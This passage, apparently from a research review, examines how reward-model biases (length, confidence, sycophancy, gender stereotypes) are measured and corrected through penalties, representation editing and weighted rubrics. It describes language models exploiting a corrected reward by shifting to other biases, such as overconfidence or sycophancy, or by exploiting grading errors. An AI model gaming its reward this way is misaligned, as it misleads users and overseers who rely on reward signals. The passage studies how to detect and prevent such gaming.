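Li and colleagues tried τ from 0.1 to 10 for length. At 0.1, the model behaved much like an ordinary one. At 10, its scores depended least on length, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell substantially. They chose τ = 1, which gave the highest accuracy on that benchmark.

RM-Bench would have led to a different choice. Its overall score was slightly higher at τ = 10 (70.2) than at τ = 1 (69.4). The score on hard pairs rose from 47.9 to 64.4, while the score on easy pairs, where simple heuristics often suffice, fell from 88.9 to 74.9. The best weight thus depends on how often length is a useful clue in the test data, which the training labels leave uncertain.

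Penalising two biases at once weakened both corrections. The phrase appeared in 40% of the training pairs, and 70% of those uses were in preferred answers. A penalty on length alone reduced the correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.424, but with a penalty on the phrase as well, the correlation was 0.445. When the phrase was added to worse answers, accuracy was 82.6% for the ordinary model, 88.6% with a penalty on the phrase alone and 84.4% with both penalties. The model with both penalties still had the highest overall score on RM-Bench.

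### Moving the bias elsewhere

A reward model can have many biases, and removing one may lead the language model to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the shift. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change either.

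For example, suppose half of a language model's answers are long and cautious, and the other half are short and confident. They are equally good, but the reward model gives one undeserved point for length and another for confidence. Both kinds of answer then get the same score, so training favours neither. If a developer removes the point for length, the confident answers score one point higher, and with c = 1 their share rises from 50% to 73%.

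Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem. If length and confidence vary independently in that set, the test will show that the score no longer depends on length and still depends on confidence as much as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none was published with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

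Their remedy is to examine answers from language models optimised against the corrected reward, while tracking several biases as well as correctness. They recommend using at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. These checks can only detect a shift to a bias that someone is tracking.

DIR's evaluation meets some of these standards. The team trained two language models, measured the length of their answers and tested them on several tasks. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose. But the results for the length penalty do not show whether the language models' confidence or sycophancy changed. The experiment with two penalties tested only reward models.

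### When length is a sign of quality

A longer answer can be better because it includes a necessary step or a useful example, so removing all information about length would also remove information about quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some recent reward models already overcorrect. The researchers compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems (184 words on average) with concise (171 words) and verbose (477 words) versions of correct answers. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data selected to avoid a preference for length, chose it less often when it was verbose, and so sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

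One reply is to weaken the requirement of independence from length. Fein and colleagues require only that length should not affect the score when correctness is the same. Another reply is to train the reward model on pairs designed to separate the quality of the content from its verbosity, as Kim, Oh and Lee do in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. Both replies depend on knowing whether two answers are equally good. This is fairly easy to check in mathematics, but for open-ended questions it may require the same judgements that were biased to begin with.

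Fein and colleagues also test a much simpler correction than DIR. They average the reward model's internal representations of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from the representations. This reduced biases related to length, position and expressions of uncertainty, but did little to reduce sycophancy. DIR's penalty can in principle detect more complicated dependence, but it is unclear whether it would work on sycophancy in general, since its sycophancy test used a single phrase.

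### Rubrics with fixed signs

Gaebler and colleagues replace the single opaque score with a weighted sum of scores for specific behaviours, extending the rubric approach that Isley and colleagues used for university admissions. The rubric has 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and is based on Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The experiments used 89 of the items. A language model scored each answer on those 89 and also ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights to the rankings.

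A bias in the rankings can then appear as a readable weight. For Gemma, one of the three language models tested, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers made the weight negative and trained the language models on the highest-scoring answers. The models then rated the same piece of writing after a user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. The negative weight substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

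A more general safeguard is to restrict the signs of the weights in advance, so that desirable behaviours cannot have negative weights and undesirable ones cannot have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight. This version gave similar results. Like a flip rate, the restriction is an assumption from outside the data, but it is much easier to supply because it requires knowing only whether a behaviour is good or bad. It would not help much with length, which can be either good or bad.

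The rubric also limits biases by leaving information out. One item covers treating people differently because of their gender, but it does not record which gender benefits. In a test on job recommendations, the researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour gender stereotypes. As that share grew, language models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, for films as well as jobs. Those trained with rubrics changed little, with or without restricted signs. Other items could still carry the bias if they were correlated with the stereotype.

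This partly addresses bias substitution, because a broad rubric makes more of the possible substitutes visible. Changing the weight on political lean, for example, had little effect on how harmful the answers were. However, the language model can still exploit grading errors and behaviours missing from the rubric. When the penalty on sycophancy is strong, even a small grading error can make the more sycophantic of two answers score higher. Gaebler and colleagues selected from a fixed pool of answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that stronger optimisation might find weaknesses that this procedure did not.
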